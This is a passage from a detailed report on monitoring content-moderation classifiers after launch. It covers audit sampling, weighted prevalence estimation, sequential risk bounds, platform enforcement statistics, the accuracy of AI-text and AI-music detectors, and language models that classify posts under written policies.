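With 400 labels, the margin of error is 3.9 points at 80% accuracy, 4.3 points at 26%, and at most 4.9 points at any accuracy. The fall from 80% to 26% in the running example is more than ten times the largest of these margins. Even 25 labels, with a margin of about 17 points, would be enough to detect the fall. At two minutes per post, one reviewer could label 400 posts in about 13 hours.

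The same sample can reveal a collapse in the classifier's performance in a single language. If 5% of posts are in Portuguese, about 20 of the 400 labelled posts will be too, which gives a margin of error of 17 to 19 points. That is too wide for tracking small changes but narrow enough to detect a 54-point fall.

The sample has to include posts the classifier let through. In the running example, labelling only demoted posts would hide almost all of the failure.

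| Posts that reviewers label | Accuracy at launch | Accuracy later |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 80% | 26% |
| Demoted posts only | 86% | 80% |
| Promoted posts only | 73% | 20% |

With 400 labels in each period, a fall from 86% to 80% is barely distinguishable from chance. Labelling only promoted posts would work in this case, but it would not show whether the classifier had started to demote good posts.

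### When violations are rare

Useless posts are so common in the running example that a small sample contains hundreds of them. Serious violations are much rarer. If one post in 1,000 is a serious violation, labelling 10,000 random posts will turn up about 10, and chance could easily make that 5 or 16. A count of 20 the next month would not be a statistically significant increase. If the classifier caught 7 of the 10, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Measuring the violation rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 labels, or nearly 13,000 hours of reading.

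The usual answer is to sample likely violations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does it. They measure prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content, because a post that a million people see matters more than one that nobody sees. Each item gets a weight

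w = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

where the score comes from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers and the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Engineers choose ν and γ. Setting both to 0 gives every item nearly the same chance, while setting both to 1 favours items with many views and high scores. An item's probability of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. The estimate then divides by that probability:

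prevalence = Σ (views × Y / p) / Σ (views / p)

Here Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much, so the classifier's scores influence which items reviewers read but don't bias the result. At Pinterest, adding scores to the weights increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas.

The drawback is that a few labels can carry a lot of weight. Suppose the network has a million posts, 1,000 of which break a rule. Its classifier gives high scores to 20,000 posts, including 800 of the violations, and low scores to the other 980,000, including the remaining 200. Reviewers label 5,000 posts from each group. They find about 200 violations among the high-scoring posts, each representing 4 posts, and about one among the low-scoring posts, representing 196.

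The estimate is 200 × 4 + 1 × 196 = 996, very close to the truth. But if the sample had happened to include no low-scoring violations, the estimate would have been 800, and with three it would have been 1,388. The margin of error is about ±400, compared with ±620 for 10,000 purely random labels, so it shrinks by only a third even though reviewers see twenty times as many violations. For questions unrelated to the score, such as the average length of a post, the unequal weights make the 10,000 labels only as precise as about 5,200 random ones.

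This matters most when the classifier is failing. Suppose violations double and all 1,000 new ones are fluent enough to get low scores. The estimate is still right on average, but its margin of error grows to about ±950 because nearly all the new violations are in the group that reviewers sample thinly. Dobi and colleagues write more generally that drift in the scores tends to widen the confidence interval but leave the estimate unbiased. An operator should therefore treat a suddenly wider interval as a warning.

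Weighted sampling still needs many labels. Pinterest typically collects 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the rate. A language model supplies most of these labels by following a written policy. Experts label "gold sets" to test the model, and people recheck a random part of each day's sample. The model's accuracy on the gold sets was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', at less than a tenth of the cost.

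Small labelling mistakes matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose a labeller, human or machine, catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. If the true rate is 0.1%, the labeller will report 1.09%, and most of the reported violations will be harmless. A standard correction is

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

where r is the share of violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless posts that it flags. But the result depends on knowing f almost exactly. If a validation test puts f at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, double the truth. At 1.1%, it is below zero. Pinterest normally leaves its figures uncorrected and tracks r and f separately. Dobi and colleagues report that, in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does, and more labels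 don't fix that.

### Checking every week without false alarms

An operator who labels posts continuously will want to check the results continuously, but repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the network's engineers test every week whether accuracy since launch differs from its normal level, using all the labels so far and a 5% limit. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and about 32% after fifty. The Bonferroni correction would keep this chance to 5% or less, but it is stricter than necessary because each week's test reuses the data from earlier tests.

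*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, replaces the ordinary margin of error with a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. Later work on sequential risk monitoring started from this paper.

Some of these bounds work like a betting game. A gambler who plays at fair odds has at most a one-in-forty chance of multiplying her stake by forty, however long she plays and however often she counts her money. The monitor in effect bets, label by label, against the claim that the error rate is at most some value. If the claim is true, the odds are fair or worse for the monitor, so a fortyfold gain is strong evidence against the claim. The lower bound is the smallest error rate that the bets haven't yet ruled out.

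1. Before deployment, engineers use labelled posts to compute an upper bound U₀ on the normal error rate. In simulations with 1,000 labelled items, this was about 2.5 points above the measured rate.
2. After each new label, the software updates a lower bound Lₜ on the running average error rate R̄ₜ.
3. The software raises an alarm when Lₜ > U₀ + ε, where ε is again the tolerated increase.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit that the operator chooses. This guarantee covers covariate shift, label shift, concept drift and any mixture of them, because the method uses only the classifier's mistakes and doesn't model how the posts changed. The guarantee requires a fair sample of posts and correct labels.

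For the network, a normal error rate of 20% gives an upper bound of about 22.5%, and a tolerance of 5 points puts the alarm level at 27.5%. After the influx of polished posts, the true error rate is 74%. If monitoring began on the day of the change, a standard bound of this kind would pass the alarm level after about 20 labels. If 1,000 labels had already been collected in normal times, it would take about 320 more, because the earlier correct answers lower the average error rate. At 400 labels a week, collecting those 320 would still take less than a week.

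Operators can avoid the delay by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm. This guarantee is weaker because it limits only how often false alarms occur. If each test has at most a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, false alarms will be at least 1,000 steps apart on average.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also showed that the monitor can ignore harmless changes. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. With a tolerance of 10 points, moving the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently caused harm, although a person would probably consider it the mildest.

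### Correcting a model's labels with a few from people

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, aims to raise the same alarm sooner with the same number of human labels. A second model labels many posts, and people label a few. The human labels show how far off the model's labels are.

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 of the network's posts, and by its labels the classifier is wrong on 60% of them. Reviewers label another 100 posts and find that the classifier is wrong on 74%. The language model also labels those 100 posts, and by its labels the classifier is wrong on only 62%. The model has therefore understated the error rate by 12 points, and the corrected estimate is

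60% + (74% − 62%) = 72%

If the model missed 12 errors in the 100 posts and made no other mistakes, the margin is about 6.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the human labels alone. Without the model, reviewers would have to label nearly 180 posts to get a margin that small.

The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the human labels remove the model's bias. But a bad model doesn't help much. For example, if its labels favour polished posts as strongly as the classifier's do, the two sets of labels will match on every post. The model will then find no errors, and the whole estimate will come from the reviewers. The full method multiplies both of the model's figures by a number η, which the software sets from past data. When the model's labels have been uninformative, η falls towards 0 and the software relies on the human labels.

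The guarantee again limits false alarms but does not cover how quickly the method detects a problem. Zhang and colleagues measured detection speed in experiments with one human label and 15 model labels at each step. They mostly allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is more than many operators would accept.

| Test | Error passes the tolerated level | Alarm, human labels only | Alarm, with model labels |
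|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasingly noisy photographs | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model, harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The detection delay fell by 20% in the image test and by 12% in the language model test. A better labelling model reduced the delay more. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the alarm for the language model came at around step 450. A monitor that used no new labels raised no alarm during the image test.

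These gains are modest for fifteen extra labels per step, partly because a correction can push a single step's estimate below 0% or above 100%. The software has to allow for this wider range, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that model labels shorten the delay only when they reduce the variance enough to offset the looser bound.

### What platforms publish

Large platforms have drawn samples like these for years and publish some of the results. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes how the company samples views of content on Facebook and Instagram, and how its staff label the content viewed as violating or not. Two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta samples more heavily in places where violations are more common. For the rarest violations, it publishes only an upper limit on prevalence. The measure covers the parts of the services that account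 for more than 90% of views, and excludes private conversations.

The latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), include these changes.

| Share of views | Late 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Graphic violence, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

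Simple random sampling would need several hundred thousand labels or more to produce ranges this narrow. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement against nudity, and attributes the rise in graphic violence to events in the world. Prevalence can rise because people post more violations, as in the second explanation, or because the classifier misses a larger share of them, which limits its use as a measure of classifiers. Only an estimate of recall can separate the two causes.

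The figures also depend on the people who label the samples. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025 because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organized their work. Meta also said its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so later figures may not be fully comparable with earlier ones.

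YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its Community Guidelines. When YouTube (2021) introduced the metric, it put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, down more than 70% from three years earlier. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* says the rate excludes spam and livestreams, and that its confidence intervals don't allow for reviewers' mistakes.

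The rate also changes when the rules change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase in early 2025, after the company tightened its policy on online gambling.

None of these measures shows how much of what people see is empty, poor or AI-generated. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026) reports that in July YouTube tightened its rules on which channels can earn money from advertising, targeting low-quality, repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects. A repetitive video that breaks no Community Guideline can lose its advertising but stay on the site, and its views don't raise the violative view rate. The rate could therefore stay at 0.17% even if such videos made up half of what people watch.

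Platforms already sample views for review, so they could measure this by asking reviewers one more question about each sampled view. Choosing the question is harder, because professional editors hardly agree on which texts are slop.

### Late, missing and mistaken labels

Supporters of automatic monitoring object that labels come too late, but the delay depends on what the label records. If someone can judge an item by reading or watching it, the only delay is the review queue, and Pinterest gets its labels within 24 hours. Extra staff can't speed up labels that record a later event, such as a loan default. Sequential monitoring can use these labels when they arrive, but an alarm in December may concern decisions from the previous January. Lenders can look at earlier signs, such as a missed first payment, as long as these still predict default.

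Another objection is that a classifier's decisions can destroy the evidence needed to check them. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of someone it didn't hire. Content platforms have less of a problem because a reviewer can still read a removed post. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes reviewing a random sample of the items Meta has acted on. By mid-2026, about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct.

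A prevalence sample can't supply that figure because it consists of views. It contains no posts that the platform removed before anyone saw them, and very few that a ranking classifier demoted. The network would need to sample posts as well as views to find good writing that its classifier had demoted.

When the correct label depends on a later event, such as whether a loan is repaid, an operator can approve a small random share of the cases that the classifier would reject. If a bank approves 1% of these applications, each approved loan represents 100 of them, and the repayment records show how often the classifier is wrong to reject. The bank loses money on the loans that default. A platform could similarly leave a random share of posts at their normal rank when the classifier would demote them, but leaving up suspected terrorist propaganda for this purpose would be hard to justify.

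The most serious objection is that reviewers may be misled by the same polish as the classifier. If they are, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Suppose the network's reviewers label every useful or unpolished post correctly but mistake 30% of polished, useless posts for useful ones. They would measure a fall in accuracy from 84% to 48%, when the true fall is from 80% to 26%. Both measured figures are too high, but the fall would still trigger the alarm. For the measured fall to stay within an operator's five-point tolerance, reviewers would have to mistake about 82% of polished, useless posts for useful ones. If they mistook all of them, measured accuracy would rise from 92% to 98%.

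The evidence suggests that people can often recognize empty writing. The GRE raters, for example, scored the weakest model's essays far lower than e-rater did. But newer models write more convincing filler, and a reviewer with two minutes per post has little time to check whether a confident claim is true.

An operator can measure the problem by mixing posts it knows to be empty into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers call 30% of these useful, the operator can apply the correction for labelling errors here too. In the example, reviewers would call 44% of polished posts useful, and the corrected figure would be (0.44 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 20%, which is the true share. The correction is accurate only if the test posts are about as convincing as the filler that members publish.

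## The case for sorting content by whether AI made it

An operator can use an audit sample to measure how often a classifier is wrong, but auditing doesn't fix the classifier. Supporters of sorting by origin propose changing its inputs. If AI-generated posts made the classifier's rules out of date, the network can identify those posts first and handle them separately, so that the old classifier receives the kind of post it was trained on.

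Suppose AI now writes 40% of the network's posts. All of these are polished, but only 10% are useful. The other 60% come from people who write as members did at launch. Out of a million posts, 664,000 are polished, and 232,000 of those (35%) are useful, but the classifier scores every polished post 0.73. If the network removed every AI post, 73% of the remaining polished posts would be useful, and the scores would be right again without retraining.

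This works only if enough people still write unaided and they are typical of the old membership. In biomedical publishing, Kobak found signs of AI in the great majority of papers, so a classifier that received only the rest would have few papers to sort.

### Signed records, watermarks and detectors

The best-known standard for signed records of origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Users see these records under the name "Content Credentials".

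1. The camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of what it did, such as "made with a generative model".
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the file, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company.
4. A platform that receives the file computes the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key.

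If both checks succeed, the platform knows whose product signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but it still has to trust the signer. A missing record is no evidence of whether AI made the file, because most files never had a record and many websites discard them when they compress uploads. Text that a member types or pastes into a post usually has no file to carry a record.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In a scheme for text that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the language model uses a secret key and the previous word to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before it chooses each word. It then slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of unwatermarked writing contain about 100 green words, give or take 7, and chance would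 produce 140 or more in fewer than one in ten million such texts. In a 20-word comment, chance produces the same proportion (14 or more) about 6% of the time.

A watermark can therefore be strong evidence that a long text came from a particular company's model. It doesn't show who had the ideas, since a member who asks a model to translate her own essay gets watermarked text too. The platform also needs each company's help to check for its watermark, and many generators don't add one. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) describes text without a watermark as still the prevalent case.

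Laws may make markers more common. According to Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's AI Act and Chinese rules both require AI services to put machine-readable markers in their output. When they wrote, China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI-generated content in public online spaces.

AI-content detectors don't depend on the generators. But they are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI work, so they can learn shortcuts too. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) warn in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* that a detector might learn to recognize classical music if the human songs in its training data were mostly classical and the AI songs mostly pop. Tolstykh and colleagues reduced this risk for text by having 38 language models write counterparts to human texts, on the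 same subjects and at similar lengths. Even a well-trained detector measures only how closely an item resembles known AI work, which is weaker evidence than a valid signature.

### How accurate detectors are

Early detectors of AI-written text were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written texts in its own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. That year, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native writers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays on average, but hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common, predictable words.

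Some later research detectors were also unreliable on real platform data. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, presented at the social media research conference ICWSM, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) reasoned that people wrote practically all social media posts before 2019, when the language model GPT-2 appeared, so any flag on an older post is almost certainly a mistake. They tested detectors on comments from three Reddit forums and from YouTube videos by CNN, MSNBC and Fox News, all longer than 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Their text describes the comments as older than 2019, but their tables label them 2019. The difference hardly matters, since AI-written comments would still have been very rare that year.

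| Detector | Human YouTube comments flagged | Human Reddit comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 14–17% | 9–18% |
| Ghostbuster | 17–21% | 13–18% |
| Binoculars | – | 15–21% |
| RADAR | 66–69% | 40–73% |

The researchers had set RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to flag only 1% of human texts in the data used to develop them, but the false-flag rate on real comments was roughly ten to twenty times higher. Ghostbuster flagged 17.3% of the old CNN comments and 17.6% of comments from 2024, so a platform that relied on it couldn't have told whether it had started receiving AI comments.

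Dutta and colleagues also conclude that detectors may disadvantage Black users. RADAR flagged far more comments from a forum for Black Twitter posts (73%) than from a Republican forum (40%), but RAIDAR flagged fewer from the Black Twitter forum than from the Republican one. There is stronger evidence that these detectors make many mistakes than there is about whom the mistakes harm. Adding wrongly flagged old comments, labelled as human, to RAIDAR's training data reduced its false-positive rate on YouTube comments only to between 9% and 15%.

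The best current detectors do far better on longer texts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a written prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works at Pangram's maker, but other recent tests had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged any of 200 human texts, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-flag rate of about 1.5%.

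These results suggest that the 61% rate for non-native writers is out of date for the best tools. If non-native writers wrote even 300 of the 9,687 texts, Pangram's false-flag rate for them is probably below 1%. But documents in the Desai group's collection averaged 751 words, and Dutta and colleagues found in preliminary tests that detectors were even less reliable on short posts. The two studies used different detectors and texts, so they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a 60-word comment.

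An operator also has to decide which labels count as flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports very low false-flag rates for GPTZero and Pangram on real essays when only "AI" counts. GPTZero's rate rises about tenfold if "mixed" and low-confidence labels count too.

AI detectors can disagree often even when their vendors report very high accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists vendors' accuracy claims, including 99.98% for Pangram on AI-generated text and 99.39% for GPTZero on a mixture of subjects. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 newspaper articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed on 882 of them, but it labelled 108 of the AI group human and 10 of the human group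 AI or mixed. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so the comparison can't show which tool was right. Some of the disagreement may come from articles that people and AI wrote together.

### What a flag means among a million posts

Even an accurate detector can produce many wrong flags if AI posts are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table shows its results on a million posts at two shares of AI content.

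| | 40% AI | 5% AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts flagged | 360,000 of 400,000 | 45,000 of 50,000 |
| Human posts flagged | 6,000 of 600,000 | 9,500 of 950,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 83% |
| AI share of unflagged posts | 6.3% | 0.5% |

When 5% of the content is AI-generated, one in six of the same detector's flags is wrong. With a false-flag rate of 15%, typical of detectors in the ICWSM study, only 24% of flags would be right. With the 97% detection rate and 0.01% false-flag rate that Desai and colleagues measured, 99.8% would be right.

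Imperfect sorting can still help the old classifier. In the example at the start of this section, AI writes 40% of posts. If this detector removes the posts it flags, 64% of the remaining polished posts are useful. The score of 0.73 is then 9 points too high, down from 38. The scores don't fully recover because the detector still misses 40,000 AI posts, all polished.

A 1% error rate can be serious for an individual member. Someone who writes 100 posts a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. If the detector instead reacts to a person's style, a few members will get most of the false flags.

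Checking everything also costs money. At the list prices in the Desai group's paper, checking a million documents of average length would cost $376,000 with Pangram and $27,000 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Shorter posts would cost less.

### Detectors and new generators

A detector is a classifier, so its inputs can change too. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained detectors on 30 measurable traits of a text, such as sentence length and vocabulary. They tested two of the detectors on output from language models released after the training data. One detector missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts but under 1% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The other, trained on a different dataset, missed 3% of GPT-5.2's texts and 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

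The second detector's 3% is less impressive given that it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) in its own test data. The number of paragraphs influenced it most. It had learned to associate single-paragraph texts with AI, and the typical human text it wrongly flagged had one paragraph. Paragraph count is a shortcut feature, and a platform might buy this detector to protect another classifier from such features.

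Larger detectors trained on more varied data seem to cope better. Tolstykh and colleagues retrained their detector without text from one company's family of models, then tested it on a model from that family. They did this for DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama, and the F1 score for AI text fell by about one point at most. This is an easier test than a future model would be, because the excluded models were no newer than the rest of the training data. Desai and colleagues came closer to that harder test with 200 stories that people or AI wrote after the detectors' training ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the fiction in their main collection.

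An operator can't easily audit a detector by asking reviewers who wrote each post. Tolstykh and colleagues cite research in which people often did little better than chance at this. To measure false flags, the operator can run the detector on its own old posts, as in the ICWSM study. To measure misses, it can have each new language model write some posts and count how many the detector catches. But the old posts won't reveal problems with recent human writing. The detector that flagged far more human sentences from 2020 than from 2010 would have looked fine if tested only on the older ones.

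### Deezer's system for music

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, has used its own AI-music detector since the beginning of 2025. Afchar and colleagues at Deezer have explained how such a detector can work. A typical music generator has one part that composes a compressed version of a song and another, the decoder, that turns it into sound. Decoders leave faint, regular traces. The researchers passed 25,000 real tracks through nine versions of four kinds of decoder and trained a model to tell the copies from the originals, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. Each copy had the same music and file quality as its original, so the model could learn only the traces.

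When Afchar and colleagues trained their detector on one kind of decoder and tested it on another, it usually caught almost nothing. It seems to detect only the traces it was trained on and to label everything else human. A platform using such a detector would see fewer flags when a new generator became popular, just as it would if people stopped uploading AI music. Adding the new decoder to the training data restored accuracy, so they recommend updating detectors regularly, like antivirus software.

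Deezer's deployed system looks for entirely AI-generated tracks. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the system recognizes music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio, and Deezer can add others if it has examples of their output. Deezer says it has made progress on detecting music from generators even without such examples.

When Deezer flags a track, it labels the track as AI-generated, stops its algorithms from recommending it and keeps it out of its editors' playlists. It did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. By the end of 2026, users will also be able to exclude AI music from their search results. A flag alone doesn't remove a track or stop its royalties. But according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the company will now take down AI tracks that people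 use for streaming fraud or that nobody has streamed for at least six months.

Deezer told RTL that it filters 99.9% of AI music (*90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour*, 2026). *MUSEBENCH* (2026), an outside test, measured a balanced accuracy of 97.6% for Deezer's published detector, which may differ from the one in use. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of AI and human tracks that a detector gets right. If a detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of human tracks, it would exclude 2,160 of them from recommendations on a day with 90,000 human uploads.

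Deezer's main reason for sorting by origin is fraud, in which people use software to play tracks and collect the royalties. Deezer (2026) reports that up to 85% of monthly streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. Part of this gap may come from Deezer's policy of taking AI songs out of playlists, which would leave them with fewer ordinary listeners and so raise the fraudulent share of their streams. Deezer's Manuel Moussallam told Michigan Public (2025) that the company did this partly to see how many people would choose the songs unprompted.

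Sorting by origin also misses most of the fraud. AI tracks account for at most 3% of streams on Deezer, so even if 85% of those streams are fraudulent, they contribute no more than 2.6 percentage points of the 8% of all streams that are fraudulent. At least two-thirds of fraudulent streams therefore went to music that Deezer hadn't identified as AI-generated.

### Origin is not quality

The main objection to sorting by origin is that the classifier was built to judge something other than whether AI wrote a post. A nurse can dictate notes about a new ward procedure and have a language model turn them into a clear post, while another member writes three paragraphs of platitudes unaided. A perfect detector would set aside the nurse's post and pass the platitudes to the old classifier, which would rate them highly for being polished.

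Detectors are also least reliable on AI-assisted work, and definitions of AI content differ most there. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that a language model had edited as AI prose, including texts with the lightest edits, which changed a median of 2% of the words. Their best model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified 81% of the edited texts correctly, compared with 96% or more in the other categories. Gao and colleagues found that TikTok's definition covers anything that AI generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv's covers only works that AI made entirely or mostly.

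Many platforms therefore judge content by the same rules whatever its origin. Gao and colleagues studied the published policies of 40 social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that 25 explicitly apply their existing rules to AI-generated content, while only five restrict posting it beyond those rules. LinkedIn's reviewers, for example, label posts as generic or original, not as human or AI. The streaming service Tidal combines the two approaches. In 404 Media's *Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI generated music*, the company says it won't pay for music that is 100% AI-generated but wants artists to be free to create with AI tools.

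Users may care whether AI made something for its own sake, which is a good reason to label content but not to rank it lower. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, which Deezer commissioned, that 80% of respondents in eight countries wanted labels on AI music, including music that people had made with AI's help.

Supporters of sorting reply that origin can still be useful evidence about quality when combined with other evidence. In the example with 40% AI posts, a network that demoted every flagged post would lose 36,000 useful AI posts and 2,400 useful human ones, or 14% of all useful posts. It could instead have reviewers label a sample of flagged posts, learn that about 10% are useful, and train a separate classifier to find the useful ones by traits such as specific detail. The old classifier would still score the unflagged posts.

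Detectors may also come to provide evidence of who supplied a text's ideas, which is more relevant than whether AI wrote the words. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote a text and who decided what it would say. GPT-6.1 Sol identified the source of the ideas correctly 90% of the time. A network could use that judgement to treat the nurse's post differently from one that a model both planned and wrote, although a person's ideas can be empty too.

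However a network defines origin, the link between origin and quality can go out of date, just as the link between polish and quality can. If better models raised the useful share of AI posts from 10% to 40%, a classifier that still applied the old penalty would demote good posts, even if the detector correctly identified them all as AI-written.

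## The case for replacing fixed classifiers with language models and evidence of behaviour

Monitoring, audits and sorting by origin all leave a classifier's assumptions in numbers that nobody can read. To change an assumption, a platform has to collect new examples, label them and retrain the classifier. This typically takes weeks for a classifier that handles text, images and video together, according to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026). Supporters of a fourth approach would put the assumptions in words by giving a language model the platform's policy along with each post. Staff could then change a rule by editing a sentence. Supporters would also use evidence that doesn't depend on what a post says, such as when its author's accounts post and from which devices.

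### From a written policy to a verdict

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for anyone to download, is one openly documented classifier of this kind. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy behind its training labels and has to infer it from the examples. The new model receives the policy every time it classifies something.

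1. Staff write a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for each label, and a few short examples close to the line. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can cope with about 10,000.
2. Software sends the model the policy and one post.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict in the format that the policy asks for. This can be a single digit, or the number of the broken rule with a short explanation.
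4. Other software acts on the verdict, as it would with any classifier.

If writing tools start adding invented figures to the imaginary network's posts, as in the earlier example, staff could add "Figures count only if the post says where they come from" to the policy, and the new rule would apply starting with the next post.

Some problems of fixed classifiers remain when language models replace them. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that compares the probability the model gives to "violation" with a threshold. Such a system still needs calibration, and its threshold can become outdated.

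OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on texts that it had to classify under several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger version scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the general model it was adapted from (OpenAI, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores. If each text came with ten policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy. But OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model working from the policy alone.

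The larger version fits on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. But writing out reasoning for every post is slow and expensive. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content the slower model should check.

That brings a fixed classifier back into the system. OpenAI sets its filters to miss very little that matters, which is easier when detecting a subject such as biology than when judging quality. If the network sent the language model only posts that its old classifier scored below 0.7, flawless filler with a score of 0.99 would never reach the model.

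### A test against Bluesky's moderation

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared several general-purpose models with the moderation system that the social network Bluesky used. They labelled 1,000 random posts from 2025 by hand, then gave the models Bluesky's label definitions, its principles and a set of detailed rules.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
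|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (free to download) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The models caught far more violations than Bluesky's system, which made no false flags, but even Gemini's flags were wrong 45% of the time. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so Gemini's recall has a margin of error of about 18 points. The researchers supplied the correct labels themselves, without professional moderators.

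Given only the label definitions, the models flagged far too much. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute. Bluesky's public feed carried 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. Checking every post at that rate would take around 53 copies of the researchers' setup running day and night. The researchers paid $49 to check 4,000 posts using Gemini 3.5 with the full policy, so checking all of Bluesky's posts at that price would cost about $46,000 a day. Text-only posts would cost less, and a platform could probably negotiate a better price.

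Smaller models can need much less computing power. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model about 1% of the size of leading ones that returns a verdict in under 200 milliseconds. In the researchers' own tests, its F1 for hate speech was 91% under policies that were not in its training data, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. The smaller model's F1 for harassment was only 73%.

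### When the policy changes but the verdict doesn't

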